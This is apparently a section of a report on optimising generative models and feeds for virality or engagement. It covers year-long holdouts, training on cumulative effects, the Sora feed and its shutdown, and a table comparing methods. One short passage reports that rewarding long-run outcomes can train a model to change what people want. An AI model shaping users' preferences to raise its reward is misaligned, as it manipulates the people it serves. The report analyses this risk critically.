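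An uneven change is more dangerous. Suppose people who reply start pressing the button twice as often because they want fewer interruptions of any kind. The rate among replies rises to 0.8%, and the estimate for a reply drops to 60%, although people value the tweets as much as before. The log wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a developer could look for it by regularly asking a random sample of users whether they had valued a notification. The survey would also help detect a general decline in value, which a model can't detect if its fixed starting assumption is that half of the notifications have value.

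### Effects that take months to appear

A week-long test can't show whether a gain lasts. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) propose that platforms run *long-term holdouts*, in which a representative group of users keeps the existing design for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the year's changes. The holdout group would receive only changes meant purely to prevent direct and immediate harm. The platform would compare the two groups on retention, satisfaction, and measures such as well-being. It would publish the overall results, submit the experiment to an independent audit, and start a new holdout group each year.

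Holdout groups don't need to be large by a platform's standards. If the rest of the platform is much larger, a holdout would need about 20,000 users to detect a one-percentage-point difference in a retention rate near 50%, at the usual significance level and 80% power. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to oversample minors and very heavy users, so that the average doesn't hide harm to a small group.

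Platforms can run such experiments. Twitter kept a group of users without personalised feeds for years, and Meta did the same with a group that saw no advertisements. Both companies shared results. Moehring and colleagues hope that requiring platforms to publish such results would make them give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but nobody has tested this.

If a developer freezes the trained generative model used for a holdout, it will go out of date, and the new model may perform better only because its data are fresher. Moehring and colleagues warn that a holdout becomes artificially poor if the platform stops retraining the models behind it. It would be fairer to freeze the old system's design but keep retraining it on recent data.

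Even a fair holdout measures a year's changes together, so it can't show which of them helped. Users in the holdout also see posts by people who have the new version, so the test can't show what the platform would be like without that version. The results also arrive late. Meta released eight versions of its social chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025, so a year-long test of the first would have ended after the last was released.

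Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training should account for the cumulative effects of AI use. Developers mostly train models on immediate judgements of single replies, but a reply that pleases someone today may harm them if they get similar replies for a year. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Ratings from the first few weeks would probably have recorded only the productivity gain.

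Recommender systems that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, but people may come back to a service because they are addicted to it.

Denton and colleagues argue for new methods but do not supply one. They acknowledge that diary studies and longitudinal surveys are hard to run on a large scale. A model's influence is also difficult to separate from everything else in a person's life, and the findings usually come too late to affect training. Someone would also have to decide what counts as well-being, but people disagree about it and may want things now that are bad for them later. Denton and colleagues don't want developers to impose one fixed idea of welfare, but they leave open how to weigh present wishes against later effects.

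Using a long-run outcome directly as a reward also risks training the model to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues proved that a long enough horizon can create this incentive. Using such outcomes to choose between finished models seems safer, although repeatedly choosing on the same measure also favors models that change what people want, to a lesser degree.

### The Sora feed

OpenAI chose a different goal for Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos launched in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the company designed the ranking to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and videos from people they were connected to took priority. OpenAI also reserved the right to remove low-quality videos made mainly as engagement bait.

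The feed still relied on engagement data. OpenAI's statement listed views, likes, comments, remixes, follower counts and the past engagement of an author's posts among the signals, but gave no weights or results. Remixing someone's video is better evidence of creativity than watching it. But remixing also spreads formats, so a feed that rewards it may still favour a kind of virality.

Letting users steer the ranking helps with drift because the preferences they state are current, but it works only for users who state them. Moehring and colleagues report that few people use the controls on existing platforms, and that the controls often seem to have little or no effect.

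OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while the leading AI companies were short of it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described the closure as part of a move from eye-catching consumer products towards business customers. An OpenAI spokesperson also mentioned growing demand for computing power in a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

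Sora's end therefore doesn't show whether the principle behind its feed works. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, but they might have fallen as far with an ordinary engagement feed once the novelty wore off. OpenAI published no comparison of the two kinds of feed, and generating video is expensive however the app ranks it.

### Declining to optimise for virality

A developer can also choose not to train for virality. What goes viral keeps changing, a post's content explains only a small part of its success, and the remedies require fresh data, long tests or assumptions that may stop being true. Virality may also be undesirable. Moehring and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement on average, even from people who say afterwards that they don't like them. Other goals are more stable, such as accurately reporting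 an article, which doesn't depend on who reads the post or how the platform ranks it.

Nobody can read everything, so a feed needs some rule for selecting posts. Showing the newest first is also a selection rule, and Moehring and colleagues point out that it rewards behaviour similar to spamming. If ten accounts each post once a day and another posts 40 times, that account's posts make up 80% of the feed. Selection also continues after a generative model is trained. If people publish its drafts and then ask for more in whichever style got the most shares, its published output will move towards what spreads, even if the developer never trained it to do so.

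This reply is more convincing for platforms than for generators. A platform has to rank posts somehow, though not necessarily by predicted shares. A generator's developer can train it for accuracy or clarity and leave the ranking to others. The generated posts may then lose views to those of competitors who optimise for engagement. An advertiser may be unable to accept that loss, while a public health agency might prefer a smaller audience to a misleading post.

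The table sets the methods against three difficulties. "Detects" means that a method can reveal a problem without correcting it.

| Method | Tastes, users or the feed change | The model changes its audience | The number misses the real objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal splits by age of data | Detects | No help | No help |
| Retraining on recent data | Reduces | May settle on a worse model | No help |
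| LOLA | Reduces, for the items being tested | No help | No help |
| Cluster features (*Anchoring Trends*) | Not tested | No help | No help |
| Value inferred from a trusted signal | Reduces, if that signal stays stable | No help | Reduces |
| Year-long holdouts | Detects gains that fade | Detects part of the effect | Detects, with suitable surveys |
| Training on cumulative effects | No method yet | No method yet | Intended to reduce |
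| A different goal, as in the Sora feed | Reduces, for users who steer | No help | Depends on the new measure |
| Not training for virality | Avoids for steadier goals | Reduces the pressure to steer | Depends on the new goal |
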